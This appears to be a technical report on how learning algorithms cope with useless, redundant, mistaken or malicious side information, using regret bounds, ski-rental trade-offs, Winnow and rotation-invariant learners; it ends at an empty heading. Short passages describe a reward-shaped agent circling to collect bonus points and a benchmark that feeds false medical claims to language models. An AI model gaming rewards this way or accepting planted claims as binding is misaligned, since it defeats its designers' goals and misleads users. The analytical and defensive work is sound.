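# How learning algorithms cope with useless, repeated, mistaken and malicious side information

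## Side information and the four ways it can be bad

Side information is anything a user gives a learner beyond the task's own data and feedback. A learner is a program that improves at a task through experience, such as one that trains on labelled photographs until it can label new ones, or one that tries actions in a game and receives rewards. The people who run these programs usually know, or believe they know, things that the data lack. Passing that knowledge on can save a great deal of training, but it can also leave the program worse off than if they had supplied nothing.

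Proposals for programs that take advice go back to 1959, when John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker". Researchers later divided the job into five steps, which Najar and Chetouani (2020) list in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, turn that into a usable form, integrate it with what the program already has, and judge its value. They add that designers often combine the last three steps. The judging is then easy to leave out.

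*Patterns for Learning with Side Information* (Jonschkowski, Höfer and Brock, 2015) gives a small example of how good side information helps. An unknown function turns 3 into 14, 5 into 30 and 2 into 9, and the rule is hard to spot. Given the intermediate results 9, 25 and 4, it is easy to see that the function squares the number and adds five. The paper defines side information as data that are neither inputs nor outputs of the function but include useful information for learning it. This report drops "useful" from the definition because the user who supplies the information often cannot be sure that it is useful. The learner in the paper also uses side information only during training, whereas a lot of side information now arrives when the system is used, as text in a prompt.

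The main forms are these:

- Extra input features. A program that drives a taxi could receive the time of day along with its position. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this example and warn that the program may overfit, which means that it picks up accidental patterns in the extra input.
- Expert recommendations. An expert, in this literature, is any source that gives the learner a recommendation in every round, however little it knows. Several people who each say every morning whether it will rain are experts.
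- A prior over hypotheses, which is a set of probabilities that the user assigns to the possible answers before any data come in. Someone who thinks a coin is probably fair puts most of the probability there before the first toss.
- Reward bonuses. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, describe an experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The environment paid a reward only at the end, so the designers added small payments for cycling in the right direction, and the program learned faster.
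- Text in a prompt, such as a patient's notes that a doctor pastes above a question to a language model.
- Specifications. A specification states what the result must satisfy, as a formula, a contract, a reward or a set of tests. A programmer who wants a sorting routine can supply a test that the output contains the same items in ascending order.

### Four faults in one forecast

Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* describes a problem in which side information can be bad in all four ways. Each morning a program must predict whether it will rain that day. It receives a yes or no from each of n experts, makes its own prediction, and learns in the evening who was right. Blum assumes nothing about the quality or independence of the experts.

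Suppose the program already reads the national weather bulletin, and five people also send it their opinions. One is a retired meteorologist who is right most of the time. Another tosses a coin, which produces useless information because the result is not evidence about the weather. A clerk sends redundant information by copying out the national bulletin. It would be only partly redundant if the clerk combined the bulletin with a glance at the sky. A farmer sends mistaken information by reporting, in good faith, the reading from a faulty barometer. The last person runs a competing forecast service and wants the program to fail, so whatever she sends is malicious information, even when it is true.

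The categories can overlap. If three neighbours repeat the farmer's mistaken reading, their advice is both mistaken and redundant. Mistaken advice can also be useful, since an adviser who is wrong nine days in ten is very informative to any program that can learn to reverse the answer. Classifying advice by intent can be hard too. Dekel and Shamir's *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (2009) studies data labelled by people of mixed quality, including workers on paid labelling sites who let a bot do the job. These workers want the fee and don't wish to hurt the learner, so their labels count as useless here. But they also disguise the labels as genuine, and Dekel and Shamir consider this deceit as damaging as deliberate malice can be.

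Blum's simplest algorithm, Weighted Majority, treats all bad advice in roughly the same way, by giving its source less weight, and it shows the limits of a single remedy. The program starts every expert with a weight of 1 and predicts the outcome whose supporters have the greater total weight. After each prediction, it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, the program makes at most 2.41(m + lg n) mistakes, where lg n is the base-2 logarithm of n.

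Useless information does little harm here. The part of the bound that depends on the number of experts is about 8 mistakes for ten experts and about 24 for a thousand, so adding 990 coin-tossers raises the bound by about 16 mistakes over any number of days. The bound rises because the program needs some evidence to identify which experts are guessing. Other learners lack this protection. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) finds that putting an unrelated sentence before a question, such as a remark that computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently, can reduce a language model's support for the correct answer.

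Repeating a report should not change the prediction, but with Weighted Majority it can. Suppose that on the first morning the bulletin counts as an expert and predicts a dry day, while the meteorologist and one other independent observer predict rain. Rain wins by two votes to one. If two clerks who copy the bulletin are added, dry wins by three to two, though the copies add no new information about the weather. Halving the weights of experts that err does not fix this, since the bulletin and its copies are right and wrong on the same days and so keep equal weights. The program has to detect that the reports share a source, which is a different task from checking whether they are accurate.

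With enough data, a learner should be able to overcome mistaken side information. After ten wrong days, the farmer's weight is 1/1024, so his barometer has little effect on the program's prediction. This remedy depends entirely on the program learning each evening whether it rained, because otherwise it has no evidence that the farmer was wrong.

The rival is harder to deal with because she adapts. She can send correct predictions for months, build up a high relative weight, and then lie on the morning of an open-air concert, without any warning in her record. She can also use repetition as an attack by signing up under a hundred names. Dekel and Shamir describe people who promote web pages in this way, posing as many users of a search engine and clicking on their own links. A designer can bound the damage by limiting how far any one contributor can move the result and by assuming a limit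 on how much of the data such people control. Dekel and Shamir do both. They let the evil teachers collude and label as they like, but assume that most of the data comes from good teachers, because the problem is hopeless otherwise. Theorists have studied a version of this problem as malicious noise.

### Loss, regret and the baseline learner

Loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, so it can be used to measure how much harm advice does. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) has the forecaster state a probability of rain p and defines the loss as |p − y|, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry day. The choice of loss affects how much harm an adviser can do. The logarithmic loss, another common one, is infinite when the forecast is zero and it rains, so a single overconfident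 adviser can give a program that copies him an infinite loss.

No program can guarantee a low total loss in every case. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which an adversary picks both the experts' predictions and the weather, and no program can beat random guessing in such a game. A program can, however, guarantee a small regret, which is its total loss minus that of a chosen comparison, usually the expert who turns out best in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret over ℓ days with N experts is at most √(ℓ ln(N+1)/2) + log₂(N+1)/2. For ten experts and a year of daily forecasts, this bound is about 23, or 0.06 a day, and the daily bound keeps falling as the number of days grows.

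Side information can do a learner a lot of harm even when its regret is low. Suppose a program would lose 30 points over a season using only its own instruments. It instead takes advice from a poor set of experts, the best of whom loses 40, and it loses 42. Its regret is 2, which looks excellent, but the advice has added 12 points to its loss. Measuring that harm requires comparing the program with the baseline learner, which is the same learner without the side information.

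A test for harm must compare the same algorithm with and without the side information. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, make this point about transfer learning, where a program that has few examples of its own task borrows examples from a related one. Write A for the algorithm, S for the borrowed data, T for the task's own data and R for the expected loss on the task. The harm is R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)), where ∅ stands for no borrowed data, and a positive difference means the borrowed data did harm. Comparing A with the best possible algorithm that uses T alone would be misleading, because some of the gap might come from the change of algorithm. With advice, the comparison is often easy to set up. Bignold and colleagues require that an agent without external information should work like any other learning agent, so an agent built that way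 serves as its own baseline.

The effect of side information also depends on how much the learner already knows. Wang and colleagues point out that a program with no labelled data of its own is close to guessing, so even poor borrowed data will seldom make it worse. Once it has plenty of its own data, a source that differs only slightly from that data can hurt. A test that finds no harm early on is therefore weak evidence that the same learner will be unharmed when it has much more data.

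Counting the program's own no-advice forecast as one more expert connects the two comparisons. The best expert is then at least as good as the baseline, so the bound on regret is also a bound on harm. With nine advisers and the program's own forecast, that bound is 23 points in a year. In this field, "does no harm" nearly always means that any harm is small and has a known limit. Depending on the application, a user may also need to ask about consistency, robustness and smoothness (how the result varies with the quality of the advice).

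### Evidence and binding instruction

So far, we have assumed that the learner can reject side information, but some kinds must be accepted as true. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) defines a hint as a property that the unknown function is known to have, or formally as a set of functions that includes the true one. If the user is wrong about the property, the true function lies outside the set.

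The function from the start of this section, x² + 5, equals 14 at both 3 and −3. Suppose a user believes that the function is odd, meaning that its value at −3 is the negative of its value at 3, and the learner considers only odd functions. The learner minimises its squared error at these two points by answering 0 at both. Each answer is off by 14, and more examples would not help.

A softer approach is to penalise departures from the hint instead of forbidding them. Abu-Mostafa's method uses a weighted sum of the average error on the examples and the average violation of the hint. With equal weights, the learner in this case settles on 2.8 at both points, which is better than 0. More data still won't change that answer, because both terms are averages and their balance doesn't depend on the number of examples. If the weight on the hint is instead inversely proportional to the number of examples,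 the answer after a hundred of them is about 13.5, and it keeps rising towards 14. So even optional advice has to lose influence relative to the data, or the learner has to be able to reject it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) applies the same idea to learning from rewards. The agent favours the advised actions with a weight that decays to zero before training ends, so it still reaches the best policy if the advice was bad. Similarly, data can overturn a prior that gives the truth a one-in-a-million chance, but not a prior of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior.

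Where the information enters the learner often determines which kind it is, regardless of what the user intended. Bignold and colleagues distinguish changes to the reward, the choice of actions, the learner's internal settings and the environment. Mohan and colleagues add extra inputs and simplified descriptions of the situation.

| Point of entry | Example | Can the learner's own data correct a fault? |
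|---|---|---|
| Extra input | The time of day, for a taxi program | Yes, given enough data to learn to ignore it |
| Simplified description | The taxi's position, the destination and whether a passenger is aboard | No; the learner no longer sees the rest |
| Reward | A bonus for cycling towards the goal | Only if the bonus fades or leaves the best policy unchanged |
| Choice of action | A rule for robot football: when near the ball, kick it | Yes if the agent may decline, no if the rule overrides it |
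| Internal settings | A higher rate of exploration | Usually, unless the setting stops exploration |
| Environment | Practice that starts close to the goal | Yes, once practice moves to the real conditions |

A bonus in the reward row can teach the wrong behaviour, which is easy to miss because it looks like mere encouragement. If a bicycle program earns a point for every metre towards the goal and loses nothing for riding away, it can keep collecting points by riding in circles, and more experience will only make it better at circling. Bignold and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to set the bonus to the value of a potential function at the new state minus its value at the old one. A rider who circles back to the start then loses on the return what it gained on the way out.

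Binding information can still be appropriate. Mohan and colleagues describe safety constraints that require some quantity to stay below a threshold while the program maximises its reward. A robot, for example, should not test by experiment whether the limit on its force near people is too cautious. But an error in such a specification stays in place until a person finds it, preferably before the learner relies on it.

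Instructions and evidence can be hard to tell apart in a prompt, because a language model may receive a user's request and a pasted document as one stretch of text. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) describes a benchmark that inserts false medical claims, such as an invented contraindication, sometimes with no source and sometimes in the voice of a patient or an authority. A model should treat all of these claims as evidence and check them against what it knows. But it should obey a hospital's real rule about which drugs it may discuss, even though that rule can be worded in much the same way.

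## Deciding what guarantee to ask for

"Robust to bad advice" can mean several things, and a designer should decide which one they want before choosing a method. One learner may never do much worse than it would alone but gain very little from good advice, while another may gain a lot from good advice but fail badly when the advice is slightly off. Computer scientists have separated these properties in their work on learning-augmented algorithms, which receive a forecast of unknown quality. For some problems, they have proved how much of one property a designer must give up to get more of another.

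### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Most of this work concerns online problems, where an algorithm has to make each decision before it sees what comes next. Write OPT for the lowest cost that someone who knew the future could have achieved, and η for the error in the forecast, such as the number of days by which it was wrong. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, survey the field and give these definitions:

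- An algorithm has consistency c if its cost is at most c × OPT whenever the forecast is exactly right (η = 0).
- It has robustness r if its cost is at most r × OPT in every situation and for every forecast, however wrong.
- Its smoothness is a function f, which never decreases as the error grows, such that its cost is at most f(η) × OPT.

If the algorithm makes random choices, "cost" means the expected cost. Lower numbers are better in all three cases, so a more robust algorithm has a smaller r.

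The comparison here is with perfect foresight, not with the best expert or the baseline learner. An algorithm with a robustness of 3 may therefore still do worse than it would have done without the forecast. Assessing that harm requires working out the baseline's ratio too.

### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and who doesn't know how long the season will last. If she knew, she would buy on the first day of a season of ten days or more, and rent throughout a shorter one. OPT is therefore the smaller of 10 and the number of days in the season. A company choosing between renting cloud servers and buying its own machines has much the same problem.

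With no forecast, her best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth morning. At worst she pays 19 when 10 would have been enough, so the baseline ratio is 1.9.

Suppose she now gets a forecast and believes it, so she buys on day 1 if it is for ten days or more and otherwise never buys. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) prove in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* that this costs at most OPT + η. The rule has a perfect consistency of 1, and it is smooth, with f equal to 1 + η/OPT. But if the forecast is for 5 days and the season lasts 200, she pays 200 instead of 10, and a longer season would be worse. The smoothness guarantee still holds, because it lets the cost grow without limit as the error grows. A smooth algorithm is robust only if f levels off at some maximum, and a user who can't say how wrong the forecast might be needs that maximum.

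Kumar and colleagues hedge using a trust setting λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is long (at least the purchase price B, here 10), the skier buys on day λB. If it is short, she buys on day B/λ. Both days are rounded up to whole numbers. They prove that consistency is at most 1 + λ and robustness at most 1 + 1/λ.

With λ = 0.5, she buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one. If a long forecast is right, she rents for four days and then buys, paying 14 instead of 10, a ratio of 1.4. If a short forecast is right, she rents to the end and pays exactly OPT. A wrong long forecast is worst when the season ends on day 5, because she has paid 14 when renting throughout would have cost 5, a ratio of 2.8. A wrong short forecast is worst when the season lasts 20 days or more, because she pays 19 in rent plus 10 for the skis, or 29 instead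 of 10, a ratio of 2.9. The table repeats these calculations for λ = 0.2.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase day after a long forecast | 5 | 2 |
| Purchase day after a short forecast | 20 | 50 |
| Ratio when a long forecast is right | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Consistency bound, 1 + λ | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Worst ratio when a long forecast is wrong | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Worst ratio when a short forecast is wrong | 2.9 | 5.9 |
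| Robustness bound, 1 + 1/λ | 3 | 6 |

The actual ratios come in a little under the bounds because the skier pays no rent on the day she buys.

Under both settings, her cost ratio can be worse than the baseline's 1.9. In money, though, a wrong long forecast costs her at most 9 more than the baseline under either setting. The worst case is a season that ends on the day she buys, when the baseline skier would only have rented. When the long forecast is right, she saves 8 with the more trusting setting (λ = 0.2) and 5 with the more cautious one (λ = 0.5). The case for caution therefore depends on how often seasons end early and on the short forecasts, where the worst extra cost is 10 with λ = 0.5 and 40 with λ = 0.2. Ratios make a loss on a small bill look serious, so a user with a fixed budget may prefer to ask for a limit on the difference in cost.

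Kumar and colleagues also prove a smoothness bound for the hedged rule, and this one has a cap. The ratio is at most the smaller of 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT) and 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, a forecast of ten days and a season of eight, the bound is 1.5 + 2 × 2/8 = 2, and the skier's actual ratio is 14/8, or 1.75.

### Why the trade-off cannot be escaped

Any rule that makes no random choices must risk 2.8 from bad forecasts to get 1.4 from good ones. Wei and Zhang (2020) give a short proof of this in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*.

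Suppose the forecast is for 30 days, and the rule turns it into a purchase day, t. If the forecast is right, the skier pays t + 9 and OPT is 10, so she must buy by day 5 to keep the ratio down to 1.4. (Never buying would cost 30.) Now suppose the snow melts at the end of day t instead. Up to that morning, this season looks the same as the first and came with the same forecast, so she still buys on day t. She pays t + 9 when renting throughout would have cost t. Her ratio is 1 + 9/t, which is at least 2.8 if t is 5 or less.

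She can choose a different trade-off. Buying on day 6 gives a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 2.5, while waiting until day 10 gives 1.9 for both, which amounts to ignoring the forecast. For a general price B, she must buy by day λB + 1 to get a consistency of 1 + λ, so her robustness can't be better than 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1). As B grows, this approaches 1 + 1/λ, which Kumar and colleagues achieve. More computing power wouldn't help her, because she still couldn't tell by day 5 whether this forecast is right.

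Random choices improve the trade-off between consistency and robustness but don't remove it. Wei and Zhang show that a randomised rule with robustness γ must have a consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). When skis are expensive and robustness is capped at 3, this bound is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a rule without randomness. However, the cap applies only to the expected cost, and it assumes that whoever sets the length of the season can't see how the random choice came out. A designer worried about malicious information should check that this assumption holds.

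How much protection an algorithm must give up to benefit from good advice depends on the problem. Wei and Zhang also study a machine that must run two jobs of unknown length, where the aim is to minimise the sum of the two finishing times. Their algorithm can achieve the optimum when the forecast is perfect and still never exceed twice the optimal total when it is wrong. The best algorithm without a forecast guarantees 4/3 of the optimum, so the sacrifice is mild. However, the ski bound also appears in unrelated problems. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) concerns choosing points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. In a star-shaped network, choosing the outer points one at a time is like renting, and choosing the hub is like buying. If the advice is to choose the hub, the algorithm faces the same dilemma as the skier.

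Designers often try to get both properties by averaging the advice with a safe plan, but this can fail. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, study a company that buys electricity over a number of periods and pays an extra charge in proportion to its largest single purchase. If the advice is to buy everything at once, the averaged plan still contains a fixed share of that peak, which the company cannot undo later. The averaged plan's robustness worsens in proportion to the number of periods. Bibbens and colleagues do better with an algorithm that follows the advice only while the accumulated cost of doing so stays within a budget. Zhao and colleagues point out a similar weakness in choosing at random, at the start, whether to believe the forecast. If a skier has even a one-in-ten chance of following the believe-everything rule, her expected cost has no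 cap, because the cost of following that rule is unlimited.

### Small errors can cost as much as large ones

Consistency describes how well an algorithm performs when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness describes how well it performs with the worst possible forecast. Real forecasts nearly always fall between these extremes, where an algorithm with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness may still do very badly. Theorists call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small forecast error can make it perform as badly as its robustness guarantee allows.

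Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, prove that a leading algorithm for selling at the best price has this flaw. A trader sees a series of prices between 1 and 100 and must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. If she refuses them all, she has to take the last price, which may be 1. Without a forecast, her best rule is to accept the first price of at least 10, which guarantees her at least a tenth of the highest price. If she has a forecast of the highest price, the consistency and robustness of any fixed rule must multiply to at least 100. Suppose she settles for a consistency of 5 and a robustness of 20.

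Under the algorithm, which other researchers published in 2021, she then holds out for 20 whenever the forecast is 20 or more. If the forecast is exactly 20 and the price peaks at 19.99, she refuses it and may end up with 1. A forecast error of 0.05% can therefore reduce what she gets by a factor of almost 20. The rule that uses no forecast would have got her at least 10.

This brittleness comes from a sudden jump in the price she demands, which a designer can remove without weakening the other two guarantees. In *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) make the demanded price rise linearly with the forecast. At a forecast of 20, the trader now accepts any price of about 7.4 or more. The consistency is still 5 and the robustness still 20, but between them the loss factor is at most 5 times the factor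 by which the forecast is off. If the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.1, her loss factor is at most 5.5.

That repair isn't always available. In *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the trader can sell a little at a time, every algorithm with an optimal trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle. They warn that such an algorithm may often do worse in practice than the best one that uses no forecast. Their remedy is to have the user write down a profile, which lists the worst acceptable ratio for each range in which the true highest price might fall. The profile is strictest around the forecast and looser further away. It can also be lopsided, for a trader who fears a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low. An algorithm then finds a trading strategy that meets the profile,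 or determines that none exists.

Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, propose a simpler guarantee called ε-consistency. It requires the guarantee for good forecasts to hold whenever the error is at most a chosen ε, instead of only when it is zero. This seems the more sensible version of consistency for most users to ask for, since they can often estimate the usual error from past forecasts.

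Li and colleagues also question the ski rule's wait until day 20 after a short forecast. The wait has no benefit if the forecast is right, because the skier will never buy anyway. Buying on day 10 instead cuts her worst ratio from 2.9 to 1.9, but she can pay more when the forecast is slightly wrong. Suppose the forecast is for nine days and the season lasts ten. A skier who planned to buy on day 20 pays 10, which is optimal, while one who buys on day 10 pays 19. Buying early is better only if the season lasts at least 20 days. In an experiment with B = 10 and λ = 0.5, Benomar and Perchet found that the ratio of the early-buying version jumped from 1.5 to about 1.7 at the slightest error, although it tended to do better when errors were large. They prove the same consistency and robustness bounds for both versions, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the forecaster makes many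 small errors or a few enormous ones.

### Advice that is corrupted at random

Errors are easy to measure when the advice is a number of days or a price, but harder to measure when it is a recommendation, such as which file to delete. Researchers have measured errors in recommendations in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting how often the advice is bad.

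In one model, the algorithm receives a recommended answer at every step. With probability β, an adversary who knows everything that is coming replaces the recommendation with one of its own choosing. Otherwise the recommendation is good. The algorithm's guarantee at β = 0 is its consistency, the guarantee at β = 1 is its robustness, and the guarantees for values in between give its smoothness.

At each step, the algorithm follows the advice with probability τ, provided that the ordinary algorithm could have given the same answer. With probability 1 − τ, it ignores the advice and lets the ordinary algorithm decide. A designer can add this rule to almost any existing online algorithm.

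In caching, a computer keeps k pages in fast memory. When it needs a page that isn't there, it must fetch that page and throw another out. The advice is which page to throw out. Dallot and colleagues prove that the number of fetches is at most OPT times the smallest of 2/(τ(1 − β)), 2H/(1 − τβ) and k, plus 2k, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

For a memory of 100 pages, H is about 5.2, and the guaranteed ratio without advice (τ = 0) is 10.4. With τ = 0.5, the ratio is 4 if the advice is always good, 8 if the adversary corrupts half of it, and about 21 if the adversary corrupts all of it. This guarantee is better than the one without advice until the corrupted fraction β reaches about 0.61. Raising τ to 0.9 improves the ratio with perfect advice to 2.2, but the worst case rises to 100.

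These guarantees hold over any stretch of the sequence, so a source that is reliable in spring and poor in summer gets a separate bound for each season. A separate program can estimate β as it runs and adjust τ to match.

The weak point is the assumption that each piece of advice is corrupted independently. Weather reports that all copy one bulletin are wrong together, and the rival who lies only on the day of the concert has a low error rate but chooses when to lie. Against her, only the bound for β = 1 is safe. Dallot and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that their model ignores the size of errors and suits long sequences better than single decisions such as buying skis.

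### Matching the guarantee to the fault

A robustness cap holds for any advice, so it covers all four faults, but it is often too loose to be the only guarantee a user asks for. For example, suppose the skier with λ = 0.5 gets a useless forecast from a coin toss. In a long season she pays 14 half the time and 29 the other half, for an average ratio of 2.15. This is well under the cap of 3 but worse than the 1.9 she could guarantee by ignoring the coin. She makes only one decision, so she has no chance to learn that the forecast is worthless.

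A learner that makes repeated decisions can find out which sources are reliable, so the user can ask for low regret against a pool of sources that includes the learner's own forecast. Zhao and colleagues warn, though, that low regret doesn't make the learner robust if no source in the pool has a worst-case guarantee.

Repeated information needs a separate guarantee, because consistency and robustness are defined without regard to how many times a forecast arrives. A rule could meet both bounds and still change its decision when it receives the same forecast twice. For mistaken information, the likely size of the error matters most, and for malicious information, what matters most is how much of the input the adversary controls.

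| Fault | Guarantee to ask for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | A stated limit on the extra loss compared with the baseline learner, which grows slowly with the number of sources | Predictions get steadily worse as a user adds more coin-tossers |
| Redundant | The same decision with or without an exact copy, and nearly the same with a partial one | Two clerks who copy the weather bulletin turn a prediction of rain into one of a dry day |
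| Mistaken | Smoothness, with a good ratio up to the largest error the user expects and a cap beyond it | A trader refuses 19.99 because the forecast was 20, and ends up with 1 |
| Malicious | Robustness to any advice, or a limit on the damage for a stated corruption fraction (the share of examples or contributors that the adversary controls) | A false forecast of a short season leaves a skier renting for 200 days |

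## Limiting the cost of useless information

A user who doesn't know which inputs matter will often give a learner all of them. Suppose 1,024 inputs describe each example and only two affect the answer. One kind of learner can make more than 500 mistakes before it finds those two, while another never makes more than 42. Most of this difference comes from how the learner changes its weights after a mistake.

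### Winnow

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, introduced an algorithm for this problem called Winnow. Each example has n yes-or-no attributes, and the right answer is yes whenever at least one of k relevant attributes is present. The learner knows neither which attributes are relevant nor how many there are. It works as follows:

1. Give every attribute a weight of 1.
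2. For each example, add up the weights of the attributes that are present. Predict yes if the total reaches n/2, and no otherwise.
3. After a correct prediction, change nothing.
4. After wrongly predicting no, double the weight of every attribute that was present. Littlestone calls this a promotion.
5. After wrongly predicting yes, set the weight of every attribute that was present to 0. This is an elimination.

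For example, suppose a program tracks eight signs, A to H, and it rains exactly when A (a falling barometer) or B (a west wind) is present. The other six are unrelated to the weather. The threshold is 4.

| Day | Signs present | Total weight | Prediction | Weather | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D | 3 | Dry | Rain | A, C and D rise to 2 |
| 2 | C, D, E | 5 | Rain | Dry | C, D and E fall to 0 |
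| 3 | A, F | 3 | Dry | Rain | A rises to 4, F to 2 |
| 4 | B, G | 2 | Dry | Rain | B and G rise to 2 |
| 5 | F, G, H | 5 | Rain | Dry | F, G and H fall to 0 |
| 6 | B, C | 2 | Dry | Rain | B rises to 4, C stays at 0 |

A and B now weigh 4 each and everything else weighs 0, so the program makes no more mistakes. It has made six, and Littlestone proves it can never make more than 2k log₂ n + 2, which is 14 here.

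The proof counts promotions and eliminations separately. Eliminations never affect relevant attributes, because they happen only when the answer is no, and then every relevant attribute is absent. Each promotion doubles at least one relevant weight. A weight doubles only when the weights of the attributes present total less than n/2, so no weight can exceed n and each relevant weight doubles at most log₂ n times. With k relevant attributes, there are at most k log₂ n promotions. The total weight of all attributes starts at n, each promotion adds at most n/2, and each elimination removes at least n/2. The total cannot be negative, so there are at most two more eliminations than promotions.

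With two relevant signs among 1,024, the limit is 42 mistakes, and with two among about a million it is 82. Littlestone also shows that no learner can guarantee a much lower limit, since any method can be forced into at least 18 mistakes in the first case.

The bound limits the number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, but it doesn't predict when they will happen. A learner could be right for years and then make ten mistakes when a new kind of example arrives. The elimination step is also dangerous if any labels are wrong. If someone records a wet day as dry, the program may set the barometer's weight to 0, and doubling can never raise it again. A safer version halves the weights instead. *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (Khardon, Roth and Servedio, 2011) gives a bound for this version that comes to 64 mistakes in the 1,024-sign case,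 assuming correct labels.

### Additive updates and nearest neighbours

Winnow multiplies or divides the weights of the attributes that are present, while the Perceptron, an older algorithm, adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997), in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, prove that this makes the Perceptron far more sensitive to irrelevant attributes. They call a learner additive if its weights are always the starting weights plus some combination of the examples it has seen. If k of the n attributes are relevant, an adversary who picks the examples can force any additive learner to make at least (n + k − 1)/2 mistakes. With two relevant attributes among 1,024, that is at least 513 mistakes, and the basic Perceptron can make 4,093.

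The difference appears even without an adversary. In *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow*, an earlier version of the work, Kivinen and Warmuth (1995) found that the Perceptron's mistakes grew almost in proportion to the number of attributes even on simple random data. But Winnow's advantage is much smaller when many attributes are relevant and each example contains only a few attributes. The Perceptron's mistake bound depends on how many attributes each example contains, so a large vocabulary does it little harm if every document is short.

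Many learners have this weakness because they are rotation invariant. If each example is a point with one axis per input, rotating all the points together, including the new one, doesn't change the learner's predictions. Such a learner can't favour answers that depend on only a few inputs, because after a rotation the same answer depends on many.

Nearest-neighbour methods give a new example the label of the closest stored one. If they use straight-line distance, they are rotation invariant, because rotation doesn't change distances. Suppose the label equals one attribute, the other attributes are coin tosses, and the learner has stored one example of each label. With 10 coin-toss attributes, it mislabels 33% of new examples. With 100 it mislabels 44%, and with 1,000 it mislabels 48%, which is close to guessing. Storing more examples reduces the errors only slowly, because the irrelevant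 attributes still account for most of the distance between examples.

In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on the error of every rotation-invariant learner. The bound covers neural networks whose first layer connects every unit to every input, if they start from a symmetric random state and train by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. The target is one of d inputs plus random noise of variance σ², and the learner gets m examples per input. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the learner's average squared error exceeds the unavoidable error from noise by at least ((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m).

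With 1,024 inputs, 100 examples per input and σ² = 1, the rotation-invariant learner's bound is about 0.0099. Warmuth and colleagues prove that a multiplicative learner's error is below 0.0012 with 99% probability. The gap widens as the user adds useless inputs. The rotation-invariant learner's bound depends on the number of examples per input, so each added input requires more data to keep the error low. The multiplicative learner's error depends on the total number of examples and only on the logarithm of the number of inputs.

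A small change can give a neural network the same protection. If each weight w in the first layer is the product of two numbers, u and v, then gradient descent changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u. Small weights therefore grow slowly and large ones quickly, much as in Winnow. Warmuth and colleagues call this a "spindly" network. They compared it with an ordinary network on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and both reached 85% accuracy. When they added an equal number of random pixels to the real ones, the spindly network stayed at 85%, but the ordinary one fell to 71%.

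With the correct answer itself added as an extra input, the spindly network reached 100% and almost ignored the pictures, while the ordinary network reached 98%. Relying so heavily on the extra input is ideal if it stays correct, but if it later becomes wrong, the network has learned little from the pictures that it could use instead.

A user also needs to know when to stop training. In the linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analyse, the multiplicative and additive learners eventually reach the same solution, which fits the noise. The multiplicative learner passes close to the true answer before that, so the user has to stop training at that point. Adagrad and Adam, two common training methods, tend to learn the noise first.

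Having more examples than inputs doesn't remove the problem, even if no example is mislabeled. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies learners trained only on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether it rained, when the truth is a probability such as 70%. Even rotation-invariant learners could recover the right weights if they were trained on the exact probabilities. When they are trained on yes-or-no outcomes, their excess loss is at least of order (d − 1)/n for d inputs and n examples. A spindly network stopped at the right time achieves an excess loss of order s log d/n, where s is the number of relevant inputs.

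All this protection relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the inputs matter in the form the user supplies. If a user replaces thermometer and barometer readings with a hundred mixtures of the two, there may be no small set of relevant inputs for the learner to find.

### Hedge

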